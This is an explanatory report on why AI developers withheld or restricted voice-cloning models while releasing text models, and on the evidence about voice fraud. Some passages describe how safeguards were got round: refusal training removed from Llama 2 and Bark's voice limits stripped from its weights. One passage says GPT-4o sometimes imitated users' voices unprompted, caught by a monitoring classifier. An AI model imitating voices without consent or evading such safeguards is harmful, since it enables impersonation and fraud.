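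One of the paper's examples resembles the fraud that people fear from cloned voices. When asked to write a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the model produced a message from a traveller who had been robbed and needed money to get home. After safety training, the model refused. Such training would do little to prevent misuse of a voice model, because the words to be spoken do not show whether the owner of the voice agreed to its use.

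The refusals protected less than the tests suggest, however. Meta also published the base models, which had no safety training, and warned that developers should add it before using them. The largest base model gave toxic responses to 24.6% of the prompts in a standard test, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Anyone could download either one, so a fraudster could start with the base model or train the refusals out of the chat version. Meta tested Llama 2 as released and could not measure how it would behave after other people modified it.

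| | Voicebox, June 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta published | Paper and audio samples | Paper and weights |
| Main reason given | Potential misuse | Openness lets outsiders find and fix faults |
| Main safety work | A classifier to detect its output | Training to refuse, with more than 350 testers |
| Main weakness of that work | Much less accurate on lightly edited speech | Users can avoid or remove the refusals |

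Meta did not report a similar attempt to misuse Voicebox, such as trying to deceive a listener on the telephone or get past a bank's voice check. Biometric Update, which covers identity technology, reported alongside the Voicebox news that an Australian journalist had used a clone of his own voice to get into his account with Centrelink, the government's welfare service, and that a researcher in Britain had got into a bank account the same way. These cases show that the danger Meta cited was real, but they also count against the idea that withholding Voicebox would prevent it, since both men had used other tools.

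Meta may have released Llama 2 but withheld Voicebox because it considered whether it had a workable safeguard, as well as how much harm each model might do. It could measure and improve its safeguard for Llama 2, even if a determined user could get around it, whereas for Voicebox it had only a not very reliable way to recognize fakes afterwards. Meta never stated this reasoning, and commercial motives may also have mattered, because a free text model challenged OpenAI's main business in a way that a free voice model would not have.

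### Audiobox and a second attempt at safeguards

Meta announced its next voice model, Audiobox, in December 2023, with better safeguards. It could produce sound effects as well as speech, and it could create a voice from a written description, such as a young woman with an American accent speaking outdoors. Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Audiobox* that writers and film-makers could use this to invent a character's voice without cloning a real person's.

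On a set of expressive recordings, speech that Audiobox generated from a description alone scored 0.181 on an automatic measure of similarity to a particular speaker. Adding a sample of that speaker's voice raised the score to 0.377, close to the 0.395 for the speaker's genuine recordings. A developer could in principle let users describe a voice but not supply a sample of one.

Vyas and colleagues also used a watermark instead of relying on artefacts to detect generated audio. They hid a signal in Audiobox's output, then filtered the audio, added noise and echo, changed its volume and slowed it down. The watermark detector missed at most 0.3% of marked clips and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of unmarked ones. This is far better than Voicebox's classifier did on its harder test, but the watermark tests covered only ordinary changes to audio, not deliberate attempts to remove the signal. A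 watermark also works only if the person generating the speech leaves it on, which a developer can enforce on its own servers but not in published weights.

Meta put demonstrations of Audiobox online and watermarked their output. Anyone who wanted to add a voice had to read aloud a prompt that changed every few moments, which made it harder to use a recording of somebody else. In six months, Meta had moved from publishing samples to letting the public clone their own voices with these safeguards. But it offered the model itself only to selected researchers and institutions, whereas it had made Llama 2 available for the public to download.

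### Smaller developers go ahead

James Betker, a software engineer, had faced the same decision a year before Meta. In spring 2022 Betker published Tortoise, a voice-cloning model built at home on a computer that cost about $15,000. It worked better than Betker had expected, so Betker considered whether releasing it was ethical. Betker chose to release it, reasoning that Tortoise was good mainly at reading books aloud, that its imitations of famous people would not fool most listeners, and that any company or government could build something similar if one hobbyist could. Betker released a detector with it but withheld the training details, because a larger version might overcome its weaknesses.

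This argument from marginal risk is more careful than any that Microsoft or Meta published. Its weak point is the comparison with companies and governments, which could already build cloning tools. Ordinary fraudsters could not, and Tortoise gave them one for free. However, Tortoise was slow and its quality was limited, which weakens this objection.

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by former employees of Google and Palantir, sold voice cloning as a service. According to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*, it announced $2 million in funding and opened a public test version on 23 January 2023. On 29 January, users of 4chan posted clips in which imitations of Emma Watson, Ben Shapiro and Joe Rogan made racist and other offensive remarks, Vice reported. Less than four years after Dessa refused to release its Rogan voice, people were making their own for fun.

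ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" the next day, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). It did not say which clips came from its tool, but many of the posts named the company, and some linked to it. International Business Times quoted three remedies the company was considering: asking for payment details or identification, having users prove that a voice was theirs by reading out a set text, or closing the cloning tool and checking every request by hand.

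By 1 February ElevenLabs had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a detector and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Charging money discourages casual abuse and leaves a payment record that can help identify a culprit, but it does not show that the owner of a voice has agreed, which was the purpose of the set text. ElevenLabs began with the measure that least inconvenienced paying customers and added stronger checks later.

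The episode is also the clearest evidence from this period that public voice cloning would lead to abuse. OpenAI found no actual cases of misuse in nine months of monitoring GPT-2, while ElevenLabs had cases within days. The comparison is not quite fair, since GPT-2 was awkward to use and ElevenLabs had a simple website, and clips meant to shock are easier to spot than machine-written spam. Most of the clips also seem to have been crude provocation rather than attempts to deceive. But the episode showed that a hosted service can react quickly. ElevenLabs changed its rules for everyone in about three days, which Betker could not have done for copies of Tortoise.

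In April 2023 another start-up, Suno, tried a compromise with Bark, a model that produces speech, music and other sounds. Suno published the weights and acknowledged that Bark could clone voices, but its software accepted only synthetic voices that Suno supplied. It also released a detector. The restriction applied only to Suno's own software, so anyone with the weights could write a program without it. Within weeks, other programmers had published modified versions that accepted a user's own samples. Their work was easier because Bark represents sound with EnCodec, a codec that Meta had already published with its encoder.

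By the time Meta withheld Voicebox in June 2023, the public could pay ElevenLabs for a cloned voice or make one at home with Tortoise or a modified version of Bark. Microsoft and Meta kept some of the best systems private, while a hobbyist and two start-ups with far less money made cloning publicly available. The large companies could wait because they had other income and more to lose from a scandal, whereas ElevenLabs had no other business.

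## Voice Engine and the reasons for holding voices back, 2024

OpenAI developed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened its service to the public in January 2023. OpenAI tested the model internally on public and private voice samples. It wrote a year later that it had shown the model to senior policymakers and discussed the risks with them from the summer of 2023. The public first heard Voice Engine in autumn 2023, through the preset voices in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's programming interface.

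A few companies were also using it to copy particular people's voices. Spotify had used the model since early September 2023 to dub podcasts by well-known hosts into other languages, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI began private tests with a small group of other partners late that year. It then planned to offer cloning to developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). Up to 100 developers who applied would have got access. According to documents seen by TechCrunch, the price would have been $15 per million characters, or less than a dollar for an hour of speech.

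OpenAI postponed the launch. On 29 March it announced a preview of Voice Engine, limited to about ten developers, with no way for others to sign up. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI had scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers, according to The Japan Times (2024). Microsoft had not released VALL-E, and Meta had not released Voicebox, but OpenAI had already given its product a name, a price and a launch date before it cut the first group of customers to about a tenth of the planned size.

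### The partners' conditions and the four goals

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) set out rules for Voice Engine partners. Partners could not impersonate a person or organization without consent or a legal right to do so. They needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, and they had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices, so a hospital could clone a patient's voice but not offer a public cloning service. TechCrunch reported a further rule against using the voices of minors, dead people or political figures.

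OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. Jeff Harris, a product manager at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the company could tell from a clip which developer had generated it. OpenAI did not release the detection tool, partly because publishing it might help people break the watermark. The watermark could therefore help OpenAI trace a partner who broke the rules, but a bank or newspaper could not check a suspicious recording without OpenAI's help.

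The announcement also named four things that OpenAI wanted to encourage:

- Banks and other institutions should stop using voices as a security check.
- Policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including that it can produce deceptive material.
- Developers and others should speed up work on tracing where recordings and videos come from.

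Most of this was for other people to do, and OpenAI did not say how much of it had to happen before a wider release. It was more specific about its own part, writing that any broad release of voice cloning should check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice. The release should also have a "no-go voice list" to block new voices that sounded too much like prominent people.

OpenAI explained more clearly than Dessa had in 2019 what it would need to build, but still set no date for a decision. It also published less evidence than it had for GPT-2. Outside institutions had measured whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Voice Engine announcement described partners' projects and included audio samples, but gave no figures on how often the voices deceived listeners or how well the watermark survived tampering.

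Voice Engine was still limited to selected partners at the end of 2024, and BGR found the same in May 2025. BGR's writer guessed that OpenAI had wanted to avoid controversy in an election year. OpenAI had itself said that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year", but the American election in November 2024 did not end the restriction, so the election can explain the timing of the preview better than the length of the delay. (OpenAI later widened access to a feature called Custom Voices, according to OpenAI's *Audio blog posts*.)

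### GPT-4o and its approved voices

In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single neural network that takes in and produces text, images and sound. OpenAI began offering the text and image functions at once, but not the new voice mode. It had planned a small public test of voice mode for late June, then delayed the test by a month and expected to reach all paid Plus subscribers in the autumn. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave safety as the reason for the delay but was also using the time to improve its infrastructure.

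Voice cloning was harder to remove from GPT-4o than from a system with a separate voice encoder. GPT-4o takes the user's speech as input during a spoken conversation, so it always has a sample of at least one real voice. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, that during testing the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice without being asked.

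To deal with this, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples that used only approved voices, which it had made with actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that monitors GPT-4o's speech and cuts off the conversation if the voice does not match the preset the user chose.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of unauthorized voices that the classifier caught, and it missed none in these tests. Precision is the share of the voices it flagged that were unauthorized. In English, about four of every 100 conversations it stopped contained no unauthorized voice. The tests included other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings.

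OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal, which seems fair for ordinary use. However, the classifier was reported to catch all "meaningful" deviations, and a voice could drift some way towards the user's before it counted as one. OpenAI also did not give the number of samples, and a perfect score on 50 clips would be much weaker evidence than one on 5,000.

The result still compares well with OpenAI's control over what GPT-4o said. When OpenAI converted its tests for harmful text into spoken requests, the model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the written versions. The voice and content tests measure different things, but they suggest why a company might find it easier to restrict which voice a model uses than what it says. The voice classifier only has to check whether speech matches a particular actor, using recordings of that actor for comparison.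 A filter for harmful content has to judge whether an answer might help someone do harm, often without a reference answer to compare it with.

### The dispute over Sky

OpenAI faced a complaint about likeness even with approved voices. One of ChatGPT's original voices, Sky, reminded many listeners of the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the GPT-4o demonstration. Altman posted the single word "her" around the time of the demonstration. OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May 2024, and Johansson said it did so "reluctantly" after her lawyers wrote to ask how it had made the voice (Fortune, 2024).

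The records support OpenAI's claim that it did not clone Johansson. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) says that the casting call went out on 10 May 2023, more than 400 actors applied, and the chosen five recorded their voices in June and July, before Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September. *Washington Post* reporters checked much of this against documents and interviews. In an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, they found that the casting flier did not ask for a Johansson clone and that the Sky actor's natural voice in a test recording sounded identical to the ChatGPT voice. The actor's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film.

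It is harder to say whether OpenAI welcomed the resemblance. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the *Post* that Altman's message and his two approaches to Johansson would count against the company. These actions show that Altman wanted Johansson and liked the comparison with the film, but they don't show that anyone chose the Sky actor because she sounded like Johansson.

Voice measurements did not settle the matter either. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 professional actresses, using AI models that score how alike two voices are. Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. That leaves about a dozen who were at least as close. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar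 to Sky than Johansson was, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024), and the researchers judged that Sky and Johansson were probably not the same voice.

This is a problem for the no-go voice list that OpenAI had proposed two months earlier. A list strict enough to reject Sky for resembling Johansson might also have matched it to several other actresses, and it would have stopped the actor behind Sky from licensing her own natural voice. A looser list would miss some imitations that the public finds obvious. The list might work well against someone who uploads a recording of a president, but it can't be used to settle who has the rights to a voice when two people sound alike.

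### Consent and proof of identity

OpenAI said it feared impersonation and the use of cloned voices to get past security checks. It also said that a wide release would need a separate check for consent, which implied that Voice Engine could not verify consent itself. Its announcements did not mention legal liability or low expected income as reasons for holding back, though observers can infer these from the law and from OpenAI's business. OpenAI did not explicitly argue that it could remove cloning and keep most of the benefit, but it sold Voice Engine without cloning.

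The simplest reason for caution is that a cloned voice belongs to a particular person, who may not have agreed to the cloning. Harris said that the ability to recreate any voice made the technology dangerous, according to *OpenAI Unveils A.I. Technology That Recreates Human Voices*, a blog post based on a *New York Times* report. But people can also use text models to harm particular individuals, for example by forging a letter from a colleague, inventing a criminal record for a neighbour or writing sexual stories about a classmate.

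Speech models differ from text models mainly in how much less useful a consent rule would make them. Biographers, journalists and critics write about real people without permission all the time, and a text model that refused to help them would be much less useful. Copying a living person's voice without permission has some legitimate uses, such as satire, but far fewer. A developer can therefore require consent for voices without giving up much, although the Sky dispute shows that one person's consent may not satisfy another who sounds similar.

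A recording does not show whether the speaker agreed to its use, so the model cannot enforce a consent rule by itself. This is a good reason to add a consent check, but a weaker reason to withhold the model. In March 2024, OpenAI was already testing a check that required users to read out randomly generated text, and Meta had put a similar one in its Audiobox demonstration three months earlier.

Asking speakers to read a sentence aloud to show consent has weaknesses that could justify some delay. A fraudster could clone the victim's voice with another company's tool and have the clone read the sentence, or could trick the victim into reading it. The reading also shows only that someone agreed to be copied, not that they agreed to everything the copy will later say. OpenAI could cover these gaps with contracts and monitoring because it had only ten partners, but that would be much harder with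 thousands of customers. Still, if more testing could solve these problems, they are a reason to finish the tests, and they justify the delay less the longer it lasts.

Voice cloning raises fears about identity because people treat a familiar voice as evidence of who is calling, and some banks used software to identify customers by voice. A text message from an unknown number asking for money is much less convincing. OpenAI said it was particularly worried about voice checks on bank accounts, and ending them was the first of its four goals. In GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you*, the writer found that AI-generated video was still full of glitches and thought that voices were the only kind of fake likely to become undetectable without safeguards.

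By 2024, a voice was already poor proof of identity. A Vice reporter had fooled a bank's system with a cloned voice, and in January thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Joe Biden just before the state's primary (Fortune, 2024). Several companies sold voice cloning to the public. OpenAI could not restore trust in voices by withholding one more model, and banks would have been unwise to rely on such restraint.

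OpenAI could still have made matters worse by making cloning cheaper. TechCrunch reported that ElevenLabs charged $11 a month for 100,000 characters, about seven times what OpenAI had planned to charge. At these rates, a one-minute call would cost about ten cents with ElevenLabs and between one and two cents with Voice Engine. The difference would not matter to someone planning a single scam call, but it might matter to someone planning 100,000 calls, each with a different voice and script, because the bill would fall from about $10,000 to $1,400. The identity argument therefore applies more strongly to large-scale fraud than to the individual scams people usually have in mind. In either case, a delay would help only if banks and families used the time to find other ways of checking who was calling.

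### Law and money

A person whose voice has been copied can bring a fairly simple complaint to court. In the United States, the right to control commercial use of one's identity comes mostly from state law. In the best-known case on voices, from the 1980s, Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in its advertisements. She declined, Ford hired an impersonator, and an appeals court ruled in her favour. The head of the Recording Industry Association of America compared Johansson's position to Midler's, while Humphrey thought a jury would first have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson.

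Tennessee went further on 21 March 2024, when its governor signed the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which took effect that July. The law protects a person's voice, including simulations of it. The owner of a voice can sue people who publish a fake, as well as anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. A general text model clearly falls outside that description. A cloning tool with strict consent rules probably does too, but its developer would have a harder time showing that in court.

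The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing a replica without permission (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, Raw Story reported (*Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Two and a half years after the Voice Engine preview, protection therefore still depended on where the owner of a voice could sue.

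The European Union's AI Act treats voices and text more alike. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, starting on 2 August 2026 under the original timetable. People and businesses that use these systems face somewhat stricter rules for sound. They must disclose that a recording is a deepfake, but must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This difference is too small to explain why a company would sell a text model and withhold a voice model.

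Legal risk also did not stop developers from selling text models. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over its text systems before the Voice Engine preview, and OpenAI kept selling them. A company can avoid most lawsuits over cloned voices by not letting customers clone voices, but leaving out one function does not prevent lawsuits over training data, because those concern what the company has already done. On this view, withholding cloning was an unusually effective way to reduce legal risk.

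The dates only modestly support this explanation. Microsoft and Meta had withheld their voice models before Tennessee passed its law, and OpenAI's original launch date was two weeks before the governor signed it. OpenAI did say that policymakers' comments influenced its decision, and those comments could have included concerns about liability. Best of AI's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025), a summary of a TechCrunch article, lists regulatory scrutiny, alongside misuse, as a likely reason for the delay, but this is an observer's guess, though a reasonable one.

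OpenAI earned most of its income from ChatGPT and from access to its text models, so it could withhold voice cloning without putting the company at risk, which may have made the decision easier. Harris said that OpenAI had no immediate plans to make money from Voice Engine. This is hard to reconcile with the price list and with BGR's report that OpenAI had applied for a trademark, but OpenAI may have dropped its commercial plans along with the launch.

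OpenAI's handling of Sora, its video-generation model, suggests that the risk of convincing fakes mattered to it as well as money. It showed Sora in February 2024 without releasing it, despite the model's obvious commercial appeal. Like Voice Engine, Sora could produce convincing fakes of real events or people. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers that December but at first limited their ability to upload pictures of people. In both cases it sold the general function and restricted the part that could copy a particular person.

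The caution can be sincere even if it costs the company little. A precaution that costs little is easier to justify than an expensive one, whatever the company's motives. But a company that restricts only products it can give up at little cost has not shown how it would act if a dangerous product were its main source of income.

### What removing cloning gives up

Preset voices cover most of what people want from speech synthesis, such as reading articles aloud, answering customers or giving a chatbot a voice. Fewer people need voice cloning, but some need it badly. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They worked from the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project. Patients in her position often lack hours of clean recordings, so a model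 that needs only 15 seconds of audio can help them.

A preset voice can't restore a patient's own voice, but it can read the same words for the other partners, whose uses were less urgent. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, translated speakers into other languages in their own voices. Age of Learning, an education company, wanted a wider range of speakers than preset voices allowed. Livox, which makes communication software for people with disabilities, offered its users voices that suited them in several languages.

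OpenAI kept some of this benefit by choosing partners with such uses. A hospital is well placed to obtain consent and has little reason to impersonate anybody. But ten partners can reach only a small share of the people who might benefit, so the argument that little is lost by removing cloning depends on OpenAI admitting more hospitals and similar organizations over time, or on patients finding what they need elsewhere.

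### Weighing a narrow risk against a wide one

Even if these reasons are sound, they do not show that voice models are more dangerous than text models. People can use a text model for phishing, propaganda, malicious software, harassment or help with weapons, and in large volumes. A cloned voice is useful mainly for impersonation, and a fraudster who uses one still needs a script, which a text model can write. Spoken output is also not riskier in every respect. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI rated the model's text as slightly more dangerous than its voice for swaying political opinion, with text just inside the "medium" category and voice in "low", though that rating did not cover impersonation.

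Comparing the harm a restriction prevents with the benefit it takes away is more useful than ranking models by total harm. If developers restricted models in order of total harm, they might well have to start with text. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate the more useful comparison.

Suppose a text model produces 1,000 units of benefit and 100 units of harm, and its developer cannot separate the two. A speech model produces 100 units of benefit, 95 from preset voices and 5 from cloning, and 20 units of harm, all from cloning.

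| Decision | Benefit lost | Harm prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the text model | 1,000 | 100 | 900 worse |
| Withhold the whole speech model | 100 | 20 | 80 worse |
| Withhold only cloning | 5 | 20 | 15 better |

On these figures, withholding cloning would be sensible but withholding the text model would be a mistake, even though the text model does five times as much harm as the speech model. The calculation supports OpenAI's decision to sell preset voices and restrict the rest. It gives less support to Meta's decision to keep all of Voicebox private, though Meta had no separate encoder that it could easily remove.

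The same reasoning applies to any harm from a text model that its developer can reduce without losing much of the model's benefit. If training the model to refuse certain requests prevented 30 units of harm and removed 10 units of benefit, the developer should do that too. By this argument, voice cloning warrants stricter limits than text in general, but text developers should still look for restrictions of their own.

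The table also leaves out the other voice-cloning tools available in 2024, which fraudsters could use if this developer withheld its own. Suppose four-fifths of the harm would happen anyway. Withholding cloning would then prevent only four units of harm while giving up five units of benefit. With these numbers, the restriction does more good than harm only if it prevents more than a quarter of the harm.

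Honest users can switch to other tools as well. If four-fifths of them did, withholding would sacrifice only one unit of benefit and would again be worthwhile. The outcome depends on who can switch more easily, and there are reasons to think fraudsters can. They can use free software and ignore any rules that come with it, whereas a hospital needs a supplier that will sign a contract and protect patients' data.

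The developer could also release the model with a consent check. Suppose the check puts off some legitimate customers, so cloning yields four units of benefit instead of five. If nobody could clone voices elsewhere, releasing the model with the check would be better than withholding cloning only if the check prevented more than 16 of the 20 units of harm, or over 80%. In March 2024 OpenAI published no results showing how close its random-text test came to such a standard.

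## Evidence on fraud, deception and detection, and whether it supports the caution

When OpenAI restricted Voice Engine in March 2024, it did not publish measurements of how often cloned voices fool people or how much money victims lose to them. Researchers have since made good progress on measuring how often people are fooled. The losses are much harder to measure, because police forces and regulators record fraud losses but rarely know whether a caller used a cloned voice.

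### How well clones deceive listeners

People can mistake a synthetic voice for a human voice, or for the voice of a particular person. A fraudster posing as a bank employee needs only a human-sounding voice, since the customer doesn't know what the employee sounds like, but one posing as the customer's daughter needs to sound like her.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two kinds of deception separately. They cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using two recordings from each person.

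In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for every pair of genuine recordings of one speaker, and for 83% of the pairs that matched a genuine recording with a clone of that speaker's voice. Other pairs were genuine recordings of different people with similar voice embeddings, and the median listener judged only 11% of these to be the same person. Listeners could tell similar voices apart quite well, but they still mistook most of the clones for the real speaker.

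In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They had heard two examples of each kind beforehand. On average, they correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, when guessing would have given 50%. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

At these error rates, listening is an unreliable way to detect fake calls. If 10 of every 1,000 calls apparently from relatives asking for help were fake, and people judged them as accurately as these listeners did, they would suspect about six of the fake calls and about 323 of the 990 genuine ones. If they hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial, they would mostly be hanging up on real relatives.

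The results do not apply directly to families. The listeners were judging strangers' voices, while a mother who has heard her daughter's voice for 20 years may notice a wrong intonation. But the listeners also had nothing at stake and knew they were there to judge voices, so a frightened mother on a bad line may notice less than they did. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) covers only whether voices sound human. The study used 40 human voices, 40 clones of those voices, each made from about four minutes of speech, and 40 "generic" voices that ElevenLabs' software generated from a chosen gender, age and accent. In each of three experiments, 50 British listeners labelled recordings as human or AI-generated.

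| Voices in the experiment | Human voices labelled human | Clones labelled human | Generic voices labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | not included | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | not included |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could usually recognize the generic voices as artificial, but their accuracy was near chance when they tried to tell clones from human voices. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and regenerated any clones that had obvious faults. A careful fraudster could do the same for a recorded message, but not so easily during a live conversation.

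The first column of the table also shows that listeners accepted 81% of the human recordings as human when the artificial voices were unconvincing, but 62% when they were good clones. The human recordings were identical in all three experiments. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made people second-guess themselves. If the same happens outside the laboratory, good clones will also cause some people to doubt genuine calls, and that harm will not appear in fraud statistics.

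Many preset voices are copies of actors, which makes them more like the clones in these experiments than the generic voices that listeners spotted. The listeners' success with generic voices therefore doesn't show that preset voices are safe. A company that sells good preset voices already gives scammers the voice they need to pose as bank employees. Withholding cloning protects people only against the imitation of a specific person.

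Practice does not seem to help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (March 2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech but did not make listeners better at identifying it. The researchers hope that more specialized training could teach people to use the differences their brains detect. For now, a public campaign would do better to teach people to check who is calling than to listen for a fake.

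### The New Hampshire robocall

In the best-documented misuse of a cloned voice, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the political consultant Steven Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, $150 to create the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

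Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, $1 million. Prosecutors charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The case supports the fear of impersonation in an election year that OpenAI expressed two months later. It is weaker support for withholding another model, because the recording came from a service that anyone could buy. A better or cheaper clone would have made little difference to someone who had spent only $150. The call was also easy to fake, because it lasted 40 seconds, listeners could not ask questions, and recordings of a president's voice are plentiful. A fraudster who imitates a private person has to find a recording first and must usually be ready to answer questions.

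The number of people who received the call does not show how many believed it or stayed at home, so it is unclear how much harm it did. The fines were for the attempt, and were imposed on those who arranged and carried the call rather than on the developer of the voice model.

### What the official loss figures count

The most detailed official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts total losses at about $21 billion, so AI-related complaints accounted for roughly 4% of the money lost.

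The $893 million is the total loss reported in complaints that the FBI labels "AI Related". The FBI applies that label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, whether or not an investigator confirmed that AI was used. A victim may mention AI because a fraudster cloned a voice, because a website offered a fake AI investment, or because the victim merely suspected that a chatbot had written the messages. AARP, an American organization for older people, describes the figure more narrowly, as losses tied to AI-related scams, including cloned voices in calls that imitate family members in distress.

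The breakdown by type of crime is more useful.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share | How criminals may use AI, according to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | Written conversations, and fake videos and voices of celebrities |
| Business email | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | Emails in an executive's style, and sometimes a cloned voice |
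| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | Fake profiles and scripts, and cloned relatives |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | Altered voices in job interviews |

The third row includes just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. This is the nearest thing to a figure for cloned voices. The FBI introduces these as scams that use voice cloning, but its figure does not show how many were confirmed to involve a cloned voice. Cloned voices may also have contributed to losses in the other rows, so $5 million is not a total for voice cloning. Still, it is very small relative to the attention these calls receive.

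Investment fraud accounts for most of the money, but the FBI mentions generated text and synthetic voices together in this category and doesn't divide the losses between them. All investment scams cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that and the $632 million linked to AI as a sign that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. It may be right, but the gap would be the same if most of these fraudsters had used no AI.

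The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the main US consumer protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2025, up from $2.95 billion in 2024 and nearly three times the 2020 figure. The figures do not show how much of the rise came from cloned voices, although good cloning tools became available in the same years. They cover texts, emails and social media as well as calls, and the announcement does not separate cloned voices from other impersonation. People posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, and people posing as government officials took about $920 million. Some of the costliest frauds began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, a method that does not require the fraudster to sound like anyone the victim knows.

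British figures are also evidence against a simple rise in voice fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts total losses at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%. Losses to authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment, rose by 19% to £576 million. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* attributes the surge to AI in its headline, but reports that impersonation losses fell by 12%. Investment fraud rose by 40% and romance fraud by 23%.

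If cloned voices had become a major source of loss, they should have shown up most clearly in impersonation fraud. The British totals fell, so they are not evidence of an epidemic of cloned voices. The fall does not prove that cloned voices were harmless, because banks may have blocked more payments or criminals may have moved to more profitable frauds.

Companies that sell fraud protection often give more dramatic numbers. In a foreword to the same report, two such companies, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, write that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. UK Finance recorded a rise of only 7% in cases of authorised fraud that ended in a loss. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. The companies also warn of AI impersonation and deepfakes but give no figures for either. Estimates from such vendors are weak evidence even when accurate,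 because the vendors choose what to count as an attempt and benefit if banks are worried.

### Harm from generated text is even harder to see

Complaints that mention AI may undercount fraud that uses generated text more than fraud that uses generated speech. A victim who hears a relative's voice and later learns that the relative never called has a reason to suspect cloning, while someone who receives a well-written email usually has no reason to suspect that a text model wrote it.

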